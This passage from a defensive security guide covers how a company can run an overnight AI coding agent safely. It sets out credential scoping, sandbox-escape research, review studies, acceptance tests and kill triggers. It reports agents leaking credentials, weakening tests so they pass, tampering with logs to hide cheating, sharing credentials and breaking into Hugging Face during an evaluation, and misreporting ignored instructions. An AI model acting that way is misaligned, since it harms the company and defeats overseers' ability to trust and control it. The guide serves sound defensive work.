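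Attached repositories remain exposed. If a developer attaches the payroll project so the agent can copy its coding style, a hijacked agent can read all of the payroll code and include it in a billing pull request. Developers should have a reason for each extra repository they attach.

The s1ngularity malware also misused its victims' credentials. It published the stolen data by having the GitHub tool on each victim's computer create a public repository, using the login already there. Hiding the token behind a proxy wouldn't have prevented this if the proxy allowed every GitHub request, but a proxy that accepts requests only for chosen repositories should block it.

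The same problem applies to other services. If the company gives the billing agent a network secret for its payment provider to look up a test invoice, a hijacked agent could use the same secret to issue refunds. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box doesn't judge what the agent sends to a permitted host. Tracekit Box does record every use of a secret, which helps an investigation but doesn't reverse any refunds.

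The best way to prevent misuse is to limit what the credential can do. The payment provider may offer a key that can only read test data. If it doesn't, a tool outside the machine can hold the full key and let the agent do nothing but look up invoices.

For code, the company can separate writing a change from publishing it. Terok gives each task its own copy of the repository, and the agent pushes there. Nothing reaches the real repository until a person forwards it. Tracekit Box returns the agent's work as a patch, a file that lists the changes. Codex cloud shows the user a list of changes before anyone opens a pull request. In these designs the agent doesn't need permission to write to the real repository. However, a person or a trusted program has to publish the change, and a reviewer can still miss the flaw in the invoice code.

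### Storing and revoking each credential

The service that issued a leaked key has to revoke it, because deleting the key from the agent's settings leaves the thief's copy working. The deletion can also take time to affect the agent. On Claude Code, a running session keeps the old value of an environment variable until its machine restarts. Archiving an environment leaves network secrets attached to sessions that are already running, so the company should delete the secrets before archiving. Codex discards its saved containers automatically when someone changes a secret.

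After revoking a key, somebody should try to use it and confirm that it fails. This test could have caught Cline's mistake with its npm token.

The table gives a suitable arrangement for the billing job.

| Credential | Does the agent need it? | Where it should live | Scope and lifetime | How to revoke it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository token | Yes, to clone; to push only if no other program does so | In a credential proxy | The billing repository only; expires soon after the run | End the session, then revoke the token or the app's access on GitHub |
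| Registry key for downloads | Only during setup | In a setup-only secret, or a proxy if packages are installed later | Read-only, for the packages the project uses; replaced regularly | Delete it at the registry, then discard saved disks |
| Registry key for publishing | No | Nowhere; the release job uses trusted publishing | One package and one release job; lasts minutes | Remove the trusted job at the registry and delete any old keys |
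| Cloud key | No, for this job | With the production systems, away from the session | If another job needs one, read-only access to test data for the length of the run | Disable it in the cloud account and look for servers or accounts the thief created |
| Model API key | The harness does; the model doesn't | With the provider, or in a proxy if the company runs the harness | This job only, with a spending limit; replaced regularly | Delete it in the provider's console and check recent use |
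| CI secrets | No | In the CI system, available only to approved jobs | One job and one purpose; short-lived where possible | Replace each one at the service that issued it |
| Keys committed by mistake | No | Nowhere in the repository | None; treat them as stolen | Revoke them first, then remove them from the files and the history |

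## Checking the work before it is merged or run

An agent with no keys and no network connection still returns a branch, and other machines will run the code in it. CI runs the tests and build scripts, a developer may try the branch on a laptop, and the merged code runs in production. Claude Code has a command that checks out a cloud session's branch on the developer's own computer. All of these machines have access that the session lacked, so code that could do nothing in the sandbox can do harm later without a sandbox escape.

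### Files that trusted programs run later

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways to get past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agents ran on developers' own computers, where a sandbox typically lets the agent write in the project folder and protects everything else. In most cases the agent stayed within those limits, but it wrote a project file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or acted on. The attack could start with hostile text in a README, an issue or a library.

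The trusted programs were working normally. A code editor finds and runs the project's copy of Python, runs tasks the project defines, and uses Git to check the state of the folder. These features date from a time when a person had usually written or reviewed the project's settings.

| Product | What went wrong | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | The agent could alter the project's copy of Python, which an editor extension then ran | Fixed |
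| Cursor | Rules protecting Git's folder missed Git folders with other names | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent could write hook settings whose commands ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The agent could write an editor task that the host later ran | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything its list didn't forbid, and the list had gaps | The same |
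| Codex CLI | A Git command that Codex treated as safe could have harmful side effects | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker on the host | Listed as fixed, though OpenAI disputes the severity |

OpenAI agreed that the Docker behaviour was unintended and paid for the report. But it rated the problem informational because the user must first allow access to Docker's socket, according to Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All*. Google left its two flaws unpatched, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

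Google reasoned that the victim has to trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. This is less reassuring for a company that runs an agent overnight, because its developers already trust the billing project and would open the agent's branch without hesitation.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar, which sells software that monitors these handovers. Only four of the seven flaws fit the pattern exactly, while the Docker flaw and the gaps in Antigravity's macOS sandbox are more ordinary failures of isolation. Still, the pattern applies directly to cloud sessions, where the planted file takes effect later, when CI or a developer's editor opens the branch. Updating Cursor fixes the known cases in Cursor but does not protect the company's own CI, so the company needs controls where the work comes back.

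### Branch protection and CI secrets

Branch protection rules on the code host can block changes to the main branch unless they come through a pull request with the required approvals. GitHub further limits its own agent, Copilot, which can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked Copilot for the work can't approve it either, because otherwise one developer could use the agent to get around a rule that requires a second person's approval.

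Anthropic's original announcement of Claude Code on the web described a similar branch check, but according to its documentation from late November 2026, a push can update any branch. A company using the service should therefore set its own rules on GitHub. The billing repository should require approval from someone other than the developer who set up the job, with no exceptions for administrators. It should also cancel an approval when new commits arrive, because the agent may push again after the review.

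Branch protection controls the merge, but CI can run the agent's code long before then. GitHub holds Copilot's CI jobs until a person approves them, because the jobs may have access to secrets. Waiting for approval also delays the test results. Administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Claude Code pushes with the user's own authority, so the company should assume that CI starts immediately.

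Splitting CI in two gives quick test results without exposing secrets. One job runs the tests on the agent's branch with no secrets, no write access and no cache shared with release jobs. Jobs that need secrets wait for a person to approve them. A setting outside the branch has to enforce this wait, because the agent can edit the job definitions in its own branch. Anyone who approves a waiting job should first read the files it will run.

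### Files that need explicit consent

Some files deserve a separate decision because they control what other programs do. Tracekit Box refuses to apply changes to these files unless the operator explicitly allows them. Ghosh's list covers:

- CI definitions and Git hooks
- files that change how Git behaves, such as .gitattributes
- settings for the next run, including editor tasks and development containers
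- files that usually hold credentials

Commey's defaults add shell scripts and the settings folders of coding agents, such as .claude and .cursor. They also check for files that make a folder dangerous, whatever the folder is called. Git, for instance, treats any folder with the right contents as a repository, which led to one of the Cursor flaws. A company should combine the two lists and add AGENTS.md.

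Commey tested this approach as part of a larger system that checks every file, program and network request. Commey designed both the system and the 74 attacks used to test it. An allowlist combined with the kind of command sandbox that commercial agents use failed against 56 of the attacks. Commey's system failed against 2 and held another 14 for a person to review, so its result depends partly on that person's decisions. The system also completed only 4 of 7 longer workflows.

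GitHub's code owners feature can require approval from named people when particular files change. Changes to the file that names these people should require approval too. Files outside this protection can still be dangerous, because even an ordinary test is a program that CI runs.

### A staging repository or a patch

In Terok, the agent pushes to a Git gateway, a separate copy of the repository used for staging. A person can then forward all of the work to the real repository, or only certain commits or files. The agent may make dozens of small commits, but the person needs to check only the final result. The agent can't read branches that nobody copied into the gateway. Its pushes don't start CI on the real repository, because they go only to the gateway.

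*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* acknowledges that checking the agent's work puts a burden on the user and is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is hiding something. The gateway doesn't yet handle pull requests or issues, so teams that use them need an extra step.

Tracekit Box returns a patch, which its own parser reads first. Git then reads the same patch in an empty folder, without the user's settings or helper programs, and the two readings must match. Without this check, the policy could approve one change while Git wrote another. The signer, which the agent can't reach, decides on each file separately, but if it refuses any file, Tracekit Box writes none of them. Tracekit Box then checks that nobody has changed the developer's files in the meantime and writes the new versions itself.

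This ensures that the files on disk are the ones the signer approved, but those files may still contain flaws. The signer receives only each file's path and a fingerprint of its contents, so it can block an unexpected change to a CI file but can't detect a hidden flaw in the invoice code.

With either method, the reviewer should read the changes before opening the project in an editor, which might run code from it. The repository's settings can also affect how changes are displayed, so Anthropic builds Claude Code's view of them from the raw file contents.

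### Comments that start a deployment

An agent can also trigger other systems by writing a comment. Some teams deploy infrastructure by posting a command on a pull request, using tools such as Atlantis or their own GitHub Actions jobs. Claude's auto-fix replies are posted from the user's account with a label saying that Claude Code wrote them, but a program that checks only the account name will treat them as the user's.

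This could happen by accident, for example if Claude quotes a deployment command while answering a question about it. An outsider could also cause it deliberately by writing a comment that persuades Claude to repeat the command. The outsider may not have permission to deploy, but the user probably does.

Anthropic advises users to check a repository's automation before turning on auto-fix, and to consider leaving auto-fix off if a comment can deploy infrastructure or run other privileged operations. If a company wants both auto-fix and comment-triggered deployment, the deployment tool should accept commands only for code that has been approved and merged, and should require a person to confirm them somewhere the agent can't post.

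### How closely people review agents' code

Most of these controls are meant to end with a person reading the change, but often nobody does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and 23% had reviews only from other agents. A person visibly took part in reviewing only 16%, and more than a quarter of the human comments gave the agent instructions instead of assessing its code. Some developers may have read the code and merged it without comment, so the share of unreviewed changes is probably lower than 61%.

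Among repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects that still merged some work unreviewed skipped review for 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of agents' test changes.

In the billing job, the agent might weaken the test until it passes instead of correcting the invoice code. The result would look like a test change rather than a bug fix, and people on these projects are least likely to read test changes.

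Reviewers look harder at agents' security-related pull requests than at their other work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq et al., 2026) found that these pull requests took longer to review and were less likely to be merged. Even so, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses, such as injection flaws, in the security patches they merged, while rejecting other patches over minor issues. A deliberate attack would probably get less scrutiny than these patches, because nobody would label it as security work.

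Reviewing AI-written code also takes more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

None of these studies measured how many planted flaws reviewers caught, so they don't provide a catch rate for human reviewers. They show that when a rule requires only "human review", reviewers may do little more than click "approve". A better rule would specify which files the reviewer must read and what to check in them.

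### What AI reviewers and scanners catch

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer frequently missed well-known flaws such as SQL injection and commented mostly on style and typing errors. The best recent test is in *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where six AI models hid exploitable memory bugs in changes to 14 open-source libraries. Three AI reviewers tried to find and repair the bugs, and the researchers then reran each attacker's exploit to see whether it still worked.

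Across 1,088 attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% as a reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The reviewers missed at most 2.3% of attacks when the attacker had only a task description and made a single commit, but between 17% and 24% when the attacker spread the bug over a long series of real commits. Small pull requests are therefore safer as well as easier to read, so the nightly job should return one fix at a time.

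An attack counts as missed in these figures if the exploit still worked after the reviewer's repair, even if the reviewer rejected the change. That is too strict for a company that doesn't merge rejected changes. GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but repaired the wrong code in 79 of its 100 misses. Discarding those changes would cut its misses from about 9% of attacks to 2%. The Claude reviewers would improve much less, because they approved most of the attacks they missed. However, if rejected attacks don't count as misses, a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers reject harmless changes.

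The reviewers also missed different attacks. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and fewer than 3% got past all three reviewers. Adding a reviewer from another vendor is therefore more useful than running the same reviewer twice.

A passing test suite was weak evidence of safety. Reviewers ran the project's tests more often in the reviews where they missed the bug, and the tests usually passed. Reviewers that wrote their own test input caught more, perhaps partly because they already suspected something. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring the reviewer to read every changed line, test the changed code with its own input, and check that a fix still has its regression test, which would fail if the bug came back. They haven't yet tested these measures. Their attacks were all memory bugs in C and C++, so the rates may not carry over to a subtle error in an invoice.

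Conventional scanners find other problems. GitHub scans Copilot's code for exposed secrets and vulnerable packages, and uses CodeQL to look for known patterns of insecure code. It has run the same checks on code from Claude and Codex since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). These checks take no effort from the reviewer and can catch a leaked key, but code that passes them still needs review. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL flagged none of 90 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven flaws, while the models that wrote the code recognised 79% of the flaws when asked to review it.

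AI reviewers can also waste people's time. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) looked at 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that developers closed without merging. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI's feedback was useful. People who get many unhelpful comments may stop reading the important ones.

### Merging without a person

The best argument for automatic merging is that people can't review every change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average developer at the company submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier, and that agents accounted for most of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling. If low-risk changes merge automatically, reviewers have more time for the rest.

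Meta's system, RADAR, has merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers later reversed them at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. An agent's change has to pass several gates:

- The type of job that produced it must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta limits how many changes each type can merge in a day.
- A model trained to predict incidents must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for jobs with a good record.
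- An AI reviewer must find no sign of risk and be highly confident that the change is safe.
- The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so the low incident rate doesn't show that automatic review is better than human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't establish cause. The system guards mainly against accidents. Its risk model learned from past incidents, but an attacker would try to make a harmful change resemble the safe ones.

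Meta also makes an exception that closely fits the billing job. Its agents repair broken tests, but RADAR doesn't automatically merge work from jobs with "test" in their names, so that a person oversees changes to the test infrastructure.

Automatic merging is reasonable for narrow, repetitive changes, such as reformatting code with a fixed program, if the job reads no text from outsiders and can't change the files that need consent. The billing job doesn't qualify, because it reads release notes that an outsider wrote and its fix can change what customers pay. It also produces at most one pull request a night, so automatic merging would save only a few minutes of reading.

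### What to check in the overnight fix

The expected change is a small adjustment to the rounding in the file that computes totals, perhaps with an added test. A simple automatic check can flag the pull request if it changes files that the job doesn't normally touch. The reviewer should read those files first, on GitHub's website, before approving any CI job or downloading the branch.

| File in the returned change | Who should check it | Why |
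| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that computes totals | Someone on the billing team | It decides what customers pay, and a hidden flaw would run in production |
| The invoice test | The same person, against a total worked out by hand | The agent may have changed the expected answer instead of fixing the code |
| List of library versions | A developer, after an automatic check for known malicious releases | A new version brings in outside code that runs during installation |
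| Build scripts and test settings | A developer, before CI starts | CI runs them, possibly with keys the agent never had |
| CI definitions | Whoever is responsible for CI, in a separate pull request | They decide which commands run and which secrets those commands receive |
| AGENTS.md and agent settings | Whoever set up the nightly job | They steer every later run |
| Editor tasks, Git hooks, or a copy of Python | Nobody needs to approve them; reject the change and investigate | A rounding fix has no use for them, and a developer's computer may run them |
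| README and comments | The billing reviewer | The next agent will read them, and a false comment can mislead a reviewer |

The invoice test needs the most care, because passing CI means little if the agent has rewritten the test. The reviewer can run the original test against the new code. If the original fails and the agent's version passes, the agent has changed what counts as a correct invoice, and someone on the billing team has to decide whether the change is right.

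## Testing the setup, monitoring runs and stopping them

Before the first real run, the company can test the network filter, the credential proxy and the spending cap by attacking its own setup with fake secrets and harmless instructions. Reviewing the files the agent returns doesn't show whether these controls worked during the run.

### An acceptance test for the billing job

An *acceptance test* is a set of checks a setup must pass before anyone relies on it. The company should run it in the real cloud environment, with the same settings as the nightly job, but on a copy of the repository that contains no working keys or customer data. According to OpenAI, Codex's command-line tool can run a single command under its sandbox to show how the sandbox affects it, but this tests the setup on a developer's computer, not the one in the cloud.

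The test needs fake secrets and a receiver. A fake secret is a unique string that looks like a key but doesn't give access to anything. The company should put a different one in each place where a real key might end up, such as an environment variable, a settings file, an old commit and the setup script's log, so that if one turns up where it shouldn't, the company can tell where it came from. The receiver is a web server that belongs to the company, isn't on the allowlist and logs every request.

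| Test | Result if the setup works | Where to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the machine for fake keys stored in the proxy or as setup-only secrets | The search finds placeholders at most | A copy of the disk, or the script's output |
| Send a fake secret to the receiver | No request arrives | The receiver's log |
| Use a placeholder correctly, then in the wrong header | A permitted test server gets the fake key once | The test server's log |
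| Contact an unlisted host and the metadata service | Both connections fail | The proxy's log |
| Exceed the memory, disk and time caps | The host or provider enforces each one | The host's or provider's records |
| Exceed the spending cap, lowered to $1 for the test | Model calls stop | The model provider's bill |
| Push to a second branch and change a CI file | The code host refuses the push or holds the job | The code host's records |
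| Shut down the log collector or the reviewer | The run stops | The proxy's log |
| Put a harmless instruction in each entry point | The agent ignores it | The disk, the branch and the receiver's log |

A script can carry out every test except the last. It simulates an agent that an attacker fully controls, so a model's refusal to act can't hide a missing limit. Ghosh runs such a script after every change to Tracekit Box, and it takes less than half a minute. One check tries to shut down the program that approves and signs each action, and another confirms that Tracekit Box won't start without that program.

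The last test needs the real agent. Each planted instruction might be to create an empty file with a name unique to its entry point, so that any file that appears shows which instruction worked. For entry points that don't involve the model, a harmless install script can send a request to the receiver. The script will run, so the test is whether the request arrives.

Every test also needs a run in which the secret should get through. For example, the company can add the receiver to the allowlist for one session and send the fake secret again. If nothing arrives this time either, the receiver is broken, and the earlier result doesn't show that the allowlist blocked anything.

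At least one test task should be impossible, because agents may look for ways around their limits when they get stuck. In the evaluation behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 22% that none of its models had ever solved. The company running the billing agent could give it a test that needs a package it can't download. The agent should report the problem and stop, and the company can check the proxy's log for anything else it tried.

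### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

An agent can follow an instruction and then report having ignored it. The report may be a mistake, or hostile text may have included an instruction to conceal the action. The agent may also have no record of the attack, since a malicious package can send out a key without anything appearing in the transcript.

A second model that judges the transcript has some of the same weaknesses. It has only the transcript to work from, and hostile text there can influence it too. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an agent can refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call, and that a model judge can miss an agent's false claim that it has finished. Their benchmark therefore checks an attack's effects from outside the agent's workspace.

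A file that exists or a request that arrived is much harder to dispute. An empty receiver log is weaker evidence than one that shows a request, because the agent may have sent the secret to another address or encoded it so that a search for the original string finds nothing. The company should therefore also check the proxy's full list of connections for any it can't explain.

### What sixty clean runs prove

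Scripted tests mostly give the same result each time, so one failure is enough to reveal a gap. Tests of how the model responds to hostile text need many runs because its responses vary, and even a perfect score does not rule out a later failure.

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no success in 60 independent runs is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. So after 60 runs without a successful attack, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 5%.

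The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. A limit of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. At the earlier estimate of $5 per session, those tests would cost about $1,500 and $15,000. The replay of 43 real attacks, in which four models followed none, gives a limit of about 7%.

A low rate can still add up. If an exposed run is one in which the agent reads hostile text, the chance of at least one success in n exposed runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

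| Chance of success per exposed run | 30 runs | 200 runs | 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The billing job might take years to reach 200 exposed runs, because most release notes are harmless. An agent that reads every public issue could reach 200 in one night if somebody filed that many issues.

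These figures assume that an attack has the same chance of success on every run, but an attacker will try to raise that chance. Suppose an attack has 50 possible wordings, of which 49 never work and one works half the time. A tester who picks wordings at random measures a success rate of 1%, which is accurate only for an attacker who also keeps picking at random. An attacker who finds the working version in private and uses only that has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first run and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

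Runs can also affect each other through the agent's memory or a saved disk. At OpenAI, agents in separate runs used an improvised message board to share credentials and techniques that worked.

A tester can estimate the real risk more accurately by rewriting each failed instruction and trying again, as an attacker would, then reporting the success rate of the best wording found. The result still depends on the tester's skill and patience. The company should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, because the earlier result no longer applies.

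### Which events to record

Once the job is running, the company needs enough information to reconstruct what happened on any night:

- every command, with its folder and whether it succeeded
- every connection, allowed or refused, with the host and port
- every use of a secret, with its name and destination but never its value
- every file change, with a fingerprint of the new contents
- every approval or refusal, and whether a person, a fixed rule or a reviewing model decided it

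Each log entry should include the time and the session ID. The company should also keep the prompt, the settings and the text that triggered the run, because an outsider may later edit or delete the issue containing that text.

A log can miss much of what happens during a run. Tracekit Box, for example, records commands started from the host, but not the commands that those start inside the machine. If a script started from the host runs a hundred commands, the log contains one entry for the script, plus a record of any connections or secret uses that pass through the proxy.

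Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a connection opened, but not why. OpenAI (2026) combines them with Codex's logs. When a security tool flags something odd, an AI agent looks up the original request, the approvals and the tool results, and passes its analysis to the security team. The team still has to review that analysis, since the Codex logs can contain hostile text.

### Keeping the log out of reach

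An agent with root access can rewrite any log on its own machine. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

During the same incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. Any key that a session uses to send log entries should let it add entries but not read or delete them.

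The most dependable records come from outside the session: the proxy, the code host and the model provider's bill. *Telemetry*, the records a harness sends to a server, also covers the agent's requests and tool results. But whoever controls the agent's machine may be able to falsify or stop telemetry sent from it, so an unexpected gap in telemetry should raise an alarm.

Codex's telemetry export is off by default, according to OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026. In late August, AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* still had customers configure the export themselves, which is consistent with the default being unchanged but doesn't confirm it. When the export is on, Codex leaves out prompt text unless the company chooses to include it. Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining events at shutdown, so killing it abruptly may lose the last few.

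The export may not help with cloud tasks at all. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* states that Codex cloud tasks send no telemetry of this kind, and that customers get their records afterwards from OpenAI's compliance service. OpenAI describes those records as log files that can't be altered and are available within minutes. They are useful for investigations but can't block an action, so stopping runs automatically requires another mechanism.

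Claude Code's telemetry has to be switched on for cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026. The session sends telemetry over its own network, so the allowlist may need to include the collector's address. A project's settings file can turn off part of the telemetry unless the company sets that option centrally, so merging a branch that changes the file could turn off that part for later runs. Anthropic warns against putting the collector's key in the environment's variables, because everyone who uses the environment can read them.

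Since July 2026, Copilot customers have been able to centrally set where their OpenTelemetry data is sent (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI*, 2026). This control covers VS Code and the command-line tool, so companies shouldn't assume it also covers the cloud agent.

### What a signed record proves

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. Ghosh's signer also links each record to the previous one, so changing or removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Anyone with the exported file can check it later without access to the company's systems.

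The check shows that nobody altered the records after signing, but not that they were true when signed, which depends on who could use the signing key. If the signer runs under the same account as the software that manages the sessions, any program in that account could forge an entry, though the agent inside its virtual machine could not. If the signer has a separate account, only that account's owner and the host's administrator could forge one. A witness on another machine, which adds its own signature at intervals, would catch a later rewrite. All the records Ghosh reports come from the weakest of these arrangements, in which the signer and the session software share an account.

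A harmful job can still produce a record with a valid signature. If a hijacked agent hides a flaw in the invoice code, for example, the record will correctly list the edit as a permitted file change.

Missing entries are another problem, because a reader can't tell whether an event never happened or just wasn't recorded. Tracekit Box stops the session if it can't save an important record, and adds an entry noting the loss. It also refuses all further commands and connections if its signer stops responding.

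### When to stop a run automatically

Monitoring does little good if nobody has decided how to respond to an alert. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning its research network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and OpenAI is building a way to stop evaluations if nobody responds. Half an hour is too long for the billing job, because a thief can use a stolen token within minutes. An overnight run should pause before anyone checks the alert, since a false alarm loses only a night's work.

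The following events should pause the session without anyone's approval:

- A fake secret leaves the machine, or someone tries to use it. The company can leave a few in the real environment for this purpose. Reading one isn't enough, because an agent may come across it during an honest search.
- A real key or its placeholder goes to the wrong host or header.
- The agent tries to change its own limits, its log or the harness's settings.
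- The log stops arriving.
- The session reaches a resource cap.
- A reviewer or filter refuses several actions in a short time.

The last trigger needs a threshold, because stopping at the first refusal would end many good runs. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the reviewer's refusals. Codex's limit of three refusals in a row is easy to avoid, since any other outcome resets the count. Its second limit, ten refusals in the last 50 reviews, catches an agent that mixes forbidden requests with harmless ones.

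Legitimate software can also set off alarms. For example, some cloud libraries contact the metadata service automatically. The company should run a few ordinary jobs with the triggers in warning mode and fix the causes of false alarms before letting the triggers stop a session.

### What to do after a stop

The order matters because a stolen key keeps working after the session ends, and cleaning up too hastily can destroy the evidence of what the thief took.

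1. **Pause the session and cut its network connection.** Pausing keeps the contents of memory, which shutting down the machine would erase. If the provider offers no pause, stop the session but don't delete it. Turn off the schedule and every other trigger too, or the next run may start with the same hostile text.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** Include every credential the session could read or use, whether or not the log shows that it did, and check that each one has stopped working.
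3. **Keep the evidence.** Copy the disk, the logs, the original issue or release note, and the exact package versions to a place that no agent can reach. Providers delete old sessions, so this can't wait.
4. **Inspect branches and caches.** Check every branch the token could change, the CI jobs that ran, any comments the agent posted, and any accounts or keys it created. Discard saved disks and shared caches after copying them, and find out which later sessions used them.
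5. **Notify the people affected.** They include the repository's owners, the vendor, and anyone whose data or keys the session could reach.

Caches deserve particular care. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents in a separate test it ran found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache and used it to regain administrator access.

One person should receive all the reports and have the authority to keep the job switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response in early July did not know about the message board.

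The company should practise the whole procedure once with a fake secret and measure how long the session keeps running and the token keeps working. Before restarting the job after a real incident, it should find the cause, add that attack to the acceptance test and rerun it. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, two days after taking the compromised package server offline, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw in the same software.
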